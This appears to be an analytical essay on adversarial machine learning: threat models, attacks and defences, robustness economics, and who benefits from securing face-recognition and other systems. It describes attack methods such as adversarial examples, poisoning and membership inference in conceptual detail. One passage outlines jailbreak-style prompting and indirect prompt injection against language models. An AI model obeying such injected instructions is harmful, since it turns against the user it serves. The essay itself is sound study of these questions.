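# Whose safety? Who machine-learning systems are made secure for, and who bears the cost

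## What a threat model is and whom it names

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for example, starts from thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or ordinary mail, and sorts each new message by its similarity to them. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not. They can tamper with the examples, word a message so that the filter misclassifies it, or query the finished system until its outputs reveal something about the people whose data was used to train it.

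Researchers were fooling spam filters by 2004. Work on such attacks grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found how to compute small changes to an input that would make a neural network (the kind of model behind most image recognition) give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

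A defence begins with a threat model, a statement of what needs protecting, from whom, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms now in wide use, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, and most defences are used because they seem to work. So when designers call a model robust, meaning that it keeps giving the intended output when somebody tries to make it fail, the claim depends on how well they have described the attacker. Whoever writes that description also decides whom the defence serves, whom it treats as an enemy and, often, who is harmed when it errs.

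### Five basic attacks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Black and white stickers on a stop sign can cause a car's vision system to classify it as a speed-limit sign, though any driver would still see a stop sign. An attacker who has a copy of the model can find such a change in a digital image by calculating whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the model's error, adjusting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeating. An attacker without a copy can query the system, typically fewer than a thousand times with recent methods, or develop the attack on a substitute model they build themselves and hope that it also works on the real one.

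Poisoning corrupts the training data. In one early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote junk messages padded with long runs of words from ordinary email. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate those words with junk and began to throw out its users' legitimate mail, so an attack on the filter harmed the people who relied on it.

Model extraction, model inversion and membership inference draw information out of a system while leaving it working. In model extraction, a rival firm might send many queries to a paid prediction service and use the answers to train a copy that performs about as well. Model inversion uses a model to reconstruct a typical member of one of its categories. In a face-recognition model each category is a person, so the result can be a recognisable likeness of someone whose photographs were used in training, though not one of those photographs.

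Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, learning that a neighbour's record was in the training data reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. One version of the attack takes little compute and relies on models' tendency to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. The attacker submits the neighbour's record, measures the model's error and guesses "member" if the error is below a fixed threshold, such as the average error on training records.

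### The parts of a threat model

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They don't list the asset, meaning the thing worth protecting, as a separate category. They cover it under the attacker's goal, which they define as breaking the system's availability, the integrity of its outputs, or privacy. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the model will produce.

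Researchers in this field tend to use "privacy attack" for both the theft of a company's model and the exposure of a patient's record, although traditional computer security would class the theft as a breach of confidentiality. A defence against one may do nothing to prevent the other. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record from a model's outputs, makes membership inference less effective but offers no guarantee against model extraction. A developer who promises only that a system "protects privacy" has not specified whether it protects the firm or the patient.

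Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and internal design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but designers assume it in order to test against the worst case. Past results support this caution. One team of researchers bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another later defeated thirteen published defences, in each case with attacks designed for the specific defence.

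An attacker's capability is what they can control or access. For predictive systems, the NIST taxonomy lists control over part of the training data, the model's internal parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, along with query access. It also covers whether someone who plants training examples can choose their labels. For example, a person who uploads a malicious file to a virus-sharing service controls the file but not the label that antivirus tools give it.

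For altered inputs, capability also needs a number. If x is the original image and δ the change, the attacker submits x + δ, and the threat model requires that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the bars stand for some measure of size and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The choice of measure matters as much as the number. Under the measure written ℓ∞, ε caps the change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter the whole image faintly. Under ℓ0 it caps how many pixels change, so the attacker may repaint a few of them completely. Under ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance, it caps the change taken as a whole. Adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacked inputs, commonly uses a bound of this kind.

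The budget is a proxy for whether a person would still see the same thing. It simplifies the mathematics, but attackers don't have to stay within it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the model had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than by computing a perturbation. One detector is weak evidence about attackers in general, but a defence for this one could work perfectly within its stated budget and still stop none of the people attacking it.

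### The missing person

Some researchers write the threat model down formally. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attackers who cooperate, define it as a tuple, an ordered list, of seven sets:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

- Obj is the attacker's objective, such as evasion (getting a model to misread an altered input), poisoning or membership inference.
- Role is the attacker's position in the pipeline that produces and runs the model. There are eight: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client.
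- Cap records whether the attacker follows the rules and merely watches, or breaks them.
- Opt records whether the attacker adjusts each query in the light of earlier answers.
- K_M is knowledge of the model, from none to white-box.
- I is the number of queries allowed: none, one, a fixed number or no limit.
- K_D is knowledge of the data, chiefly how far the attacker's own data overlap with the training set.

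Duddu and colleagues use the notation to predict when one attacker's results will help another, and they tested several of these predictions. In one experiment, an attacker tried to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the celebrity photographs used to train a model. The attacker was right about 70% of the time with comparison models built independently, and 98% or 99% of the time with comparison models that an accomplice had copied from the target model by extraction.

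All seven sets describe the adversary, and none covers the person whose face or record is at stake. None of the eight roles belongs to a person whom the system judges. The data owner comes closest, since a data owner may supply personal data, but the tuple includes the data owner only as a possible poisoner. The paper's ethics statement does mention "data subjects", listing them first among the people whom colluding attackers may harm.

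Discrimination fits the scheme awkwardly for the same reason. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make more errors on one group than on another without any attacker, so to include this risk they assume an adversary who measures the bias. They assume this only for the analysis, not to accuse anyone, but it puts an auditor checking a lender's model for racial bias in the same place in the tuple as a thief.

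For some attacks, the objective in the notation usually implies the victim. Extraction harms the model's owner, and membership inference harms the person in the record. But the objective doesn't identify the victim of evasion, because a single entry covers both a fraudster who fools an identity check and a marcher who hides from a police camera. Duddu and colleagues checked their scheme against a large body of published attacks, including 95 papers on evasion and 70 on membership inference, and found that it could represent them. If so, researchers can specify many attacks without saying who would be harmed.

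Scholars of international security encountered this gap much earlier. Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, defined security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values" and held that the definition must specify security for whom and for which values. Anyone comparing policies must also specify how much security, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. Baldwin was writing mainly about states, but thought most of the analysis applied equally to individuals, families or humanity, and observed that a state's pursuit of its own security may conflict with an individual's. Daase (2010), in *National, Societal, and Human Security*, traces how answers to the question of whose security counts widened over some fifty years. The formal threat model of machine learning covers the threats on Baldwin's list in detail, but includes almost nothing on "for whom"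 and "at what cost".

### Five roles

Naming the people in a threat model takes more than the words "attacker" and "defender". The deployer is the company, agency or person that runs the system. A user chooses to operate it. A subject is someone the system judges or identifies, whether or not they agreed to it. A third party is anyone else who is affected by the system's behaviour or can influence it from outside. The attacker is whoever the threat model describes as trying to make the system fail, and can be any of the others.

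With language models, the same party can be the attacker in one kind of attack and the victim in another. In what Vassilev and colleagues call a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the main user, who types requests designed to get past the developer's restrictions. Those restrictions often exist to protect third parties whom the output might harm. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document, the model reads them while doing a job for the user, and the user becomes the victim.

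The user can also be the victim of a supplier. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on people who download ready-made models from public collections, in which the attacker supplies a file that runs hostile code on the machine of whoever opens it. They found six previously unknown flaws that allow this in tools that advertised security, including the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular programming library. Most of the tools and collections they examined dealt with the danger partially at best, often by shifting responsibility to the user. One tool requires the person loading a file to inspect and approve suspicious components by hand, which works only if they can recognise hostile code. If that user then builds a service on the model, they are also a deployer, and their customers' security depends on that inspection.

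The people who deploy a machine-learning system and the people it is used on can want opposite things. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a political critique of defences, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) observe that a face-recognition system cannot tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber. Distinguishing the two requires a judgement about whose purpose deserves protection, which somebody has to make outside the model.

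### One face-recognition model, three uses

Suppose a face-recognition model turns a photograph into a list of numbers, compares the list with a stored one and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, t, the system declares a match. A missed attack is one that succeeds unnoticed, and a false alarm occurs when the system treats a legitimate person as an attacker.

| Use | Who is protected | Who counts as the attacker | Who is hurt by a missed attack | Who is hurt by a false alarm |
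|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | The owner | A thief or snoop posing as the owner | The owner | The owner, who has to type a passcode |
| Identifying protesters | The police, in their ability to put names to faces, and the public they say they serve | A marcher who disguises or covers their face | The police, and the victims of any violent marcher who escapes | Someone who covered their face for health, faith or warmth |
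| Checking a benefits claimant | The public purse, and people whose identity a fraudster might borrow | Someone claiming in another person's name | Taxpayers and the person impersonated | The genuine claimant, who goes without the money |

With Face ID, the phone's owner is the user, the subject and the person protected. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's iPhone with Face ID at less than one in a million. The risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. After five failed matches the phone requires a passcode, so a false alarm takes a few seconds from the same person the lock protects. The owner can also opt out, and Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) recommended a passcode to anyone worried about a lookalike.

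At the protest, the police deploy and operate the system, and the marchers are subjects who never agreed to it. A phone thief wants the model to report a false match, whereas a masked marcher wants it to miss a true one. Researchers have shown that specially printed spectacle frames can do either. Raising the threshold t keeps more thieves out of phones but leaves more masked marchers unidentified. Lowering it to identify the marchers produces more wrong matches to third parties, who may have been nowhere near the march.

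This gets worse with scale, because a phone compares one face with one owner, while the police may search a large database. At a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison, a search through ten million faces would turn up about ten wrong people. A threat model can leave out these wrong matches entirely, because nobody was attacking and the system suspected no attack, so they count as neither missed attacks nor false alarms. The table also has no column for the peaceful marcher whom the police identify correctly, and who may be hurt because the system works.

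The benefits check looks more like the phone, since the attacker is again an impostor. In the second half of 2020 ID.me, a company that checked identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. But unlike the phone's owner, the claimant may have to face the camera to get the money, and the deployer is an agency or a company working for one.

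Those 80,000 attempts are the company's own count of what it believed were attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite the figure as evidence of attacks in the real world, but give no figure for genuine claimants the checks turned away. Without one, nobody can work out how much the defence harmed the people the benefit is meant for.

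## The case for making every system robust

The people whose identities fraudsters stole had good reason to want ID.me's checks to be hard to fool. Many researchers in adversarial machine learning extend that reasoning to learned systems in general. They hold that any system people depend on should be robust, whoever runs it. They rarely argue for this view at length, and tend to state it in an introduction or in a paragraph about the likely effects of their work.

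### Why robustness looks like a general good

An image classifier can fail without being attacked, for example because of noise in a medical scan or fog on a car's camera. Some methods help against both accidents and attacks. Yaoqing Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, trained a classifier on photographs blended with one another and with pure noise. Compared with blending photographs alone, this raised accuracy from 78.5% to 83.6% on corrupted pictures, and from 46.3% to 78.0% on adversarial examples developed on a substitute model. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.0% to 94.4%, and the classifier still misread 88% of pictures when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Yang and colleagues expected the work to benefit mostly "safety-critical applications", such as autonomous driving and cybersecurity. If so, the people who gain are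 passengers, patients and bank customers, few of whom could check the model themselves.

Finding a flaw in a model takes skill, money and often many attempts. Organised criminals and hostile states are more likely to have all three than people whom the system treats unfairly, so a weak system may benefit the powerful first. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. The fraudsters stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfakes so that the faces seemed to respond to the camera, and obtained $77 million under the stolen identities. One case can't establish who usually exploits weak systems first, but it shows how a weak check can let criminals commit fraud in the names of uninvolved people.

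A similar argument for protecting every group of users applies to language models. Attackers can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language for which it had little training data. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out that poor performance in such languages used to hurt mainly their speakers, but attackers can now use it against anyone. The speakers often live in vulnerable circumstances, so they need more protection. Yet of the 80 papers on language-model security that Lent and colleagues examined, 97% used English and only one covered a language they considered truly low-resource, Tibetan.

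Researchers also cannot easily reserve a defence for deserving systems. In *DVERGE*, Huanrui Yang and colleagues (2020) trained several small models together so that an image that fooled one would seldom fool the others. Only 3% to 6% of successful attacks carried over from one model to another, against more than 60% with earlier methods. The procedure does not depend on what the images show or who will use the result, so it could protect a scan reader in a hospital or a camera at a protest. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that no method of improving robustness can be confined to applications with a positive impact, and thought the overall effect of more secure models was "not clear-cut". Supporters of general robustness agree that the method cannot be confined, but they are firmer in favouring its use because hospitals would also lose the protection if it were withheld to keep it from the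 police.

Some systems arguably should not work at all, and critics such as Albert, Penney and colleagues hold that securing one means siding with whoever runs it. The mainstream reply is to ban such a system, because leaving it weak helps only the people who know how to exploit the weakness, and only until the deployer fixes it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) reached this conclusion in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, after studying tools that alter people's photographs before they post them online. A company can keep the altered photographs and wait for a better model, while users can't alter the copies it already has. The researchers therefore called legislation restricting face recognition the users' "only hope".

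Their evidence is strongest for photographs that a company has already collected. They note that when someone disguises their face in front of a camera, the attacker gains the advantage, because the deployer has to commit to a defence first. A ban also needs a legislature willing to pass it, and until then a stronger system is harder for its subjects to evade.

### How widely researchers held the view

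In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to describe the good and bad broader impacts of their work. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, used these statements to find out what researchers on attacks and defences took for granted. From the 1,918 accepted papers, they kept 154 whose titles contained "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" or "attack", excluding those with the phrase "generative adversarial", which refers to a different technique. They inspected the 154 by hand and kept 91 they judged relevant to security. They left out work on membership inference.

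The four authors read most of the 16 papers that the conference had singled out as "spotlights", listed recurring assumptions, and then looked for them in every statement. All four coded the spotlight papers, and two coded each of the other 75. They discussed every disagreement until they agreed. They also tried to record whether researchers assumed that technology is neutral, but dropped the question because they couldn't judge it reliably.

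Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. The coders found that 62 of these, about 70%, treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Eleven did not, and the coders could not tell for the other 15. They found that fewer statements, 38, assumed attackers are bad and defenders are good. Eight rejected that assumption, and 42 took no clear position. Only 36 statements gave a specific example of how someone might use the work, most often in self-driving cars or healthcare, and 13 raised social harms other than security problems.

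Albert and colleagues oppose the view they were measuring. They want researchers to build attacks that people can use against harmful systems, and three of the four had already published criticism of the field. Their category may also have been too broad. They associated the category with statements that robustness is a prerequisite for using AI in safety-critical settings, but someone who wants a robust car so that it doesn't kill its passengers values robustness as a means to safety. Some of the 62 may have held this more modest view.

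Impact statements are weak evidence of what authors believe. The requirement was new, and 58 of the 88 statements mainly restated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), an essay on dialogue about AI ethics, lists lack of guidance, institutional pressure and the biases of authors and referees among the problems with such statements. Albert and colleagues said their conclusion depended on the statements being accurate. Their sample also included papers only loosely connected to security, such as one on estimating averages from heavy-tailed data.

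Military bodies helped fund 32 of the 91 papers. Other government bodies funded 60 and industry 28, with some papers counted more than once. Albert and colleagues argue that funders can influence a field's values, but warn against assuming that military money leads directly to offensive technology. *DVERGE* is a counterexample to any simple link between funding and opinion. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for it, yet Albert and colleagues quote it as an example of work that did not treat robustness as good in every context.

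Later surveys cover different questions. Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 papers from 2019 to 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them. Some researchers who proposed defences described them as free of risk, impossible to misuse or even morally noble, although one team worried that attackers might study its defence to evade it. Some in the field evidently still believed that defenders are good, but these examples don't show how common that belief was.

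Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, reviewed all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them. Researchers weighed risks against benefits in 159 papers, but mentioned fairness and equity in only 18 and the protection of vulnerable people in 11. The team also interviewed 24 security researchers, most of whom described ethics as balancing harm against benefit. Researchers often leave this reasoning out of their papers, so those who write nothing about who might be hurt may still have thought about it.

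Specialists who consider robustness desirable may still not consider it urgent. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security. "Adversarial robustness to perturbations" came 65th of the 76 areas with enough ratings, although only four experts had rated it. The survey defined an important area as one that would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage, so a fraud against one pensioner would not count. The ranking left out all six areas of fairness research because too few experts rated them.

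### The deployer's narrower position

For a company, robustness is a purchase. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need it, because attacks are rare and other precautions cost less. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one as follows. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on others. The expected cost per prediction is then:

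- Ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p
- Robust model: (1 − A + z)[c_n(1 − p) + c_a p]

If both kinds of error cost the same, the two models break even when z = pA. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs. A robust replacement would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, a loss of less than one percentage point. If robustness lowered accuracy by five points instead, a successful attack would have to cost 5.5 times as much as an ordinary error for the company to break even. Training costs make robustness even harder to justify, since Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train.

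They also judge many attacks too unlikely to justify the expense of defending against them. For example, someone with enough access to alter a medical image unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record. They rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, and think existing tools such as differential privacy can deal with most attempts to extract information. The main threat they consider realistic is evasion by someone with partial or little knowledge of the model. Even against evasion, they recommend first trying other measures, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, auditing a random sample of predictions or retraining the model every quarter.

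The argument has exceptions. Raff and colleagues recommend work on robustness for governments and their suppliers, for banks, and for companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. They also expect robustness to matter more over time, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in as companies fix their ordinary security problems.

How reassuring this is depends on p, which Raff and colleagues estimated from their own judgement rather than from a count of attacks. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) offers some support, suggesting that practitioners worry little because outsiders get little access to their models. But *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that evasion and poisoning occur in practice. Lack of concern may also reflect lack of training.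 In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, though they surveyed only 12 professionals.

Records of actual harm offer evidence both for and against making every system robust. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), malicious use accounts for more than 22% of the harms in a database of AI incidents, but only 4% of the risks that developers list for their own models. Developers therefore seem to underestimate malicious use. But malicious use means using AI to harm others, which often requires no attack on a model. Privacy and security make up 8% of recorded harms, including 7% for leaks of sensitive information, which leaves about 1% for security flaws and attacks on AI systems. The harm figures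 exclude incidents that nobody detected or reported.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count. Raff and colleagues define an adversarial attack as one that works against a company's interests, and c_a as its cost to the company. They list liability as the danger for a maker of self-driving cars, so a pedestrian's injury counts only as far as the company has to pay for it. For the Chinese tax fraud, they record the $77 million but put no figure on any harm to the people whose faces the fraudsters used.

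Counting other people's losses would not always favour robustness, because it would increase the estimated harm from ordinary errors as well as from successful attacks. A patient misdiagnosed by a less accurate robust model is hurt too. The cheaper precautions also burden people. For the tax office, Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better, registration in person, which would make the fraud harder but also require honest people to travel to an office.

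## The case that defences take sides

Raff and colleagues define an attack as whatever works against a company's interests. By that definition, a person who hides from a company's cameras is an attacker, whatever their reason for hiding. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 critique by four researchers from Harvard, Microsoft and the Citizen Lab (a Canadian group known for investigating spyware), is about such people. Albert and colleagues argue that securing a machine-learning system can strengthen whoever deploys it against the people it is used on, even when those doing the work don't intend this.

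### Why a defence has politics

The argument begins with the political theorist Langdon Winner, who claimed in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a technology's design can make some social arrangements possible and rule out others. His best-known example was the low bridges over the parkways between New York City and Long Island. Buses could not pass under them, which kept people who relied on public transport, mostly poorer New Yorkers of colour, away from some public places. Winner thought there was evidence that the builders intended this. The story is contested, and Albert and colleagues cite Winner alongside a 1999 article whose title groups the bridges with "other Urban Legends". Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that a design can shut people out, even if the designer didn't intend it.

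Albert and colleagues take the idea of legibility from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott described how states replaced complicated local customs, such as those for land or family names, with standard categories that officials could record and monitor centrally. Face recognition similarly makes a crowd legible, because a camera and a database can name thousands of people who once could be identified only by someone who knew them. Albert and colleagues think this combination of legibility and scale makes machine learning unusually attractive to institutions that want to control large populations.

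People in the crowd have little say in whether a system identifies them. When Albert and colleagues were writing, anyone who wanted to opt out of Clearview AI, a company that collects photographs from the public internet to identify people, had to send it a picture of their government identity document. If people can neither refuse a system nor vote on it, fooling it may be one of their few ways to resist. But a defence that helps the system identify masked robbers also helps it identify masked protesters, because the system can't distinguish between them.

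Cryptographers had already debated a version of this question. Albert and colleagues cite Phillip Rogaway's *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) as an example of how that field has considered the effect of research directions on who can use the results. The problem is arguably harder in machine learning, because a dissident can run encryption software on their own phone, but the deployer runs the face-recognition model and decides which defences to install. When DARPA announced a programme in 2019 to make machine learning safe and impossible to deceive, Albert and colleagues asked whom it would be safe from and who would be deceiving it.

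They want the people who build defences to find out how the secured product will be used, but they do not conclude that researchers should stop building defences. The demand is modest, and its importance varies with the attack that a defence prevents.

### Three attacks that subjects might want to use

Altering an image is the simplest case. A photographer at a protest may want to publish pictures without helping the police identify the marchers. One project that Albert and colleagues describe, EqualAIs, changes an image so that software is less likely to detect a face in it. If a company trains its detector on such images, the photographer loses this option and the marchers may be identified. The same training might also stop a fraudster who submits an altered photograph to an identity check. So the defence does take the deployer's side, but the deployer may be protecting somebody else.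 (Whether tools of this kind work for long enough to be useful is a separate question.)

Albert and colleagues argue that retrieving a model by attacking it may be one of the only ways to learn whether a system that decides who gets credit relies on race or sex. They discuss this under model inversion, but recovering a model is normally called extraction, and the difference affects who loses from a defence. Hardening a model against inversion protects the people in the training data. Extraction would give an auditor a copy of the lender's model to test freely, for instance by changing an applicant's sex and leaving everything else alone. A lender that limits queries to prevent copying mainly protects its own property, and it obstructs auditors as much as it obstructs rival firms. The case that defences take sides is strongest here, though an auditor with enough queries could run the same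 comparison without copying the model.

Membership inference is the hardest case. Albert and colleagues suggest that people could use it to find out whether a face-recognition company had trained on their photographs, and so whether they could take the company to court. Hardening the model would hide that evidence. But *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) describes the risk that membership inference poses to patients whose records trained a disease model, and hardening protects them. Differential privacy, for example, would shield both those patients and a company that had taken photographs without permission. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so somebody has to decide case by case whether the people in the data have more to fear from exposure or from the company.

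Membership inference also tests only whether someone's data was used to train a model, which is less than many subjects would want to know. A face-recognition company trains a model on one set of faces and then uses it to search a stored collection, which may contain entirely different people. The technique would not reveal whether the police can find someone in that collection, which is probably what a protester most wants to know.

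### Can membership inference prove that data was used?

Research since 2020 has weakened this part of the case. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such a test can't give a court convincing evidence about a commercial model. The accuser has to show how often the test would give a false positive for a model trained without the data. Measuring that requires access to such models, but the accuser has only the one model, doesn't know what else it was trained on and can't retrain it.

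The obvious shortcuts fail. If a newspaper compares its old articles with ones published after the model was trained, the model may assign the new ones a lower probability simply because they mention new events. Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives is better but still unsound. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model never trained on the books would still assign the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because it would have learned the name from encyclopaedia entries, reviews and fan sites.

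They do accept some kinds of proof. A publisher can hide a random string, called a canary, in an article before posting it. Suppose the publisher draws the string from a set of N equally likely strings and later asks the model to rank all N by how probable it finds them. If the model never trained on the canary, and nobody else copied or reacted to it, then

chance that the canary ranks in the top k ≤ k/N

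If a canary ranked in the top ten of 1,000 possible strings, the risk of a false accusation would be at most 1%. Statistical watermarks in text work on a similar principle. Getting a model to reproduce a long passage word for word does too, though more loosely. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports, from simulations only, that planted text could produce a test result 73 times more probable if a model had trained on the data than if it had not. Canaries and watermarks must also be added before the data is collected, so they can't help someone whose holiday photographs a company collected ten years ago.

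In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence ordinary training leaves behind. They repeated the last stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer publishes its training data and methods. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then compared the result with the developer's own model, which had trained on the same data except where the inserted documents replaced the original text. This gave them the comparison that Zhang and colleagues say an outsider can never have.

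Even so, at a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught only 3.8% of documents that were new to the model and that it had then trained on once. A better statistic and a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%. Tests that used no comparison model did little better than guessing. Detection improved when a document appeared several times in training, and the test began to catch most research papers somewhere between four and eight appearances. Pooling documents also helped. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% false-positive rate. When the only comparison model was an earlier public version of the same model, it took 87 pairs.

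These results come from one small model, but they suggest that membership inference will be more useful to a publisher with an archive than to a person with one document. But people usually have several photographs of their own face, and *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) proposed pooling them to check whether a surveillance model had trained on any picture of that person. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 face-recognition models to test how well this kind of audit works. The models tended to produce more tightly clustered outputs for people in their training data. With 1,000 people in the training data, this clustering separated members from non-members almost perfectly. With 100,000, a randomly chosen member scored higher than a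 randomly chosen non-member only 64% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and method, compared with 50% for guessing.

Differences between photographs can also be mistaken for evidence. In the same study, using profile as well as frontal pictures had at least as large an effect as training on 100,000 people. A company could therefore blame a suspicious score on the angle of someone's head.

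Either side in a dispute can also manipulate the test. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) used language models to paraphrase texts before training on them, and found that nine published attacks performed much worse while the trained models remained useful. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant text that makes a model appear to have trained on a work it never used. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem that can arise without manipulation, in which close copies of a record produce a positive result for the record itself.

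Albert and colleagues claimed only that the attack could help someone decide whether they had a case, and a weak test can still give grounds for suspicion. Courts can also use other evidence. Ertan and colleagues note that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. A subject with a few photographs would probably gain much more from a right to see the training records than from a model left open to attack.

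### The arms race from masks to gait

Albert and colleagues also worry about where defences lead. They set out a hypothetical contest between a state and peaceful protesters:

1. The state uses face recognition against a protest, and the protesters put on masks.
2. The state adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing printed with patterns that confuse the software.
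3. The state uses a robustness toolkit newly released by Baidu, the Chinese technology company, to defeat the clothing. The protesters respond with 3D-printed spectacles designed to mislead the model.
4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or their gait, the way they walk.

Each technical step rests on published work, and Albert and colleagues use the sequence to show how ordinary security research could lead to more invasive surveillance. They concede that the sequence may seem far-fetched. Its weakest point is the claim about cause. The defences are responsible for the last step only if the state moves on to irises or gait because protesters had beaten face recognition.

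Part of that last step has since happened in the United States without the earlier ones. In August 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave notice that it intended to buy an iris-scanning app and database, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Immigration agents had begun using face recognition in the field only months before, and there is no sign that adversarial clothing or spectacles prompted the plan. An agency with money and few legal limits can collect several biometrics at once. If that is what happened here, withholding a defence would not have kept ICE from scanning irises, and the arms race is a poor guide to what restrains such an agency.

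### Immigration agents and police in 2025 and 2026

The face-scanning app Mobile Fortify comes close to the situation Albert and colleagues feared. Since May 2025, immigration agents at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have used it to scan people's faces with a phone and search government records for a match. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that DHS databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents have drawn on them while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. People can't opt out. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, found in a DHS document that the department would keep the data, including data on US citizens, for 15 years. DHS has defended the app by citing "strict limits" on access, use and retention, according to Vanderbilt Law School.

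The people scanned include some who came to watch the agents. In January 2026 an agent in Maine filmed an observer and told her that the department had "a nice little database" and now considered her a domestic terrorist, according to Mother Jones (2026). Three observers of immigration enforcement sued in July, alleging that DHS had illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of programmes that speed travellers through border checks. The allegation, reported in Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026), has not been proved. However, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine which show that data ICE holds on a person can reach border screening. If the observers are right, they were harmed by a system that identified them correctly, and a threat model written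 for the deployer leaves out that kind of harm.

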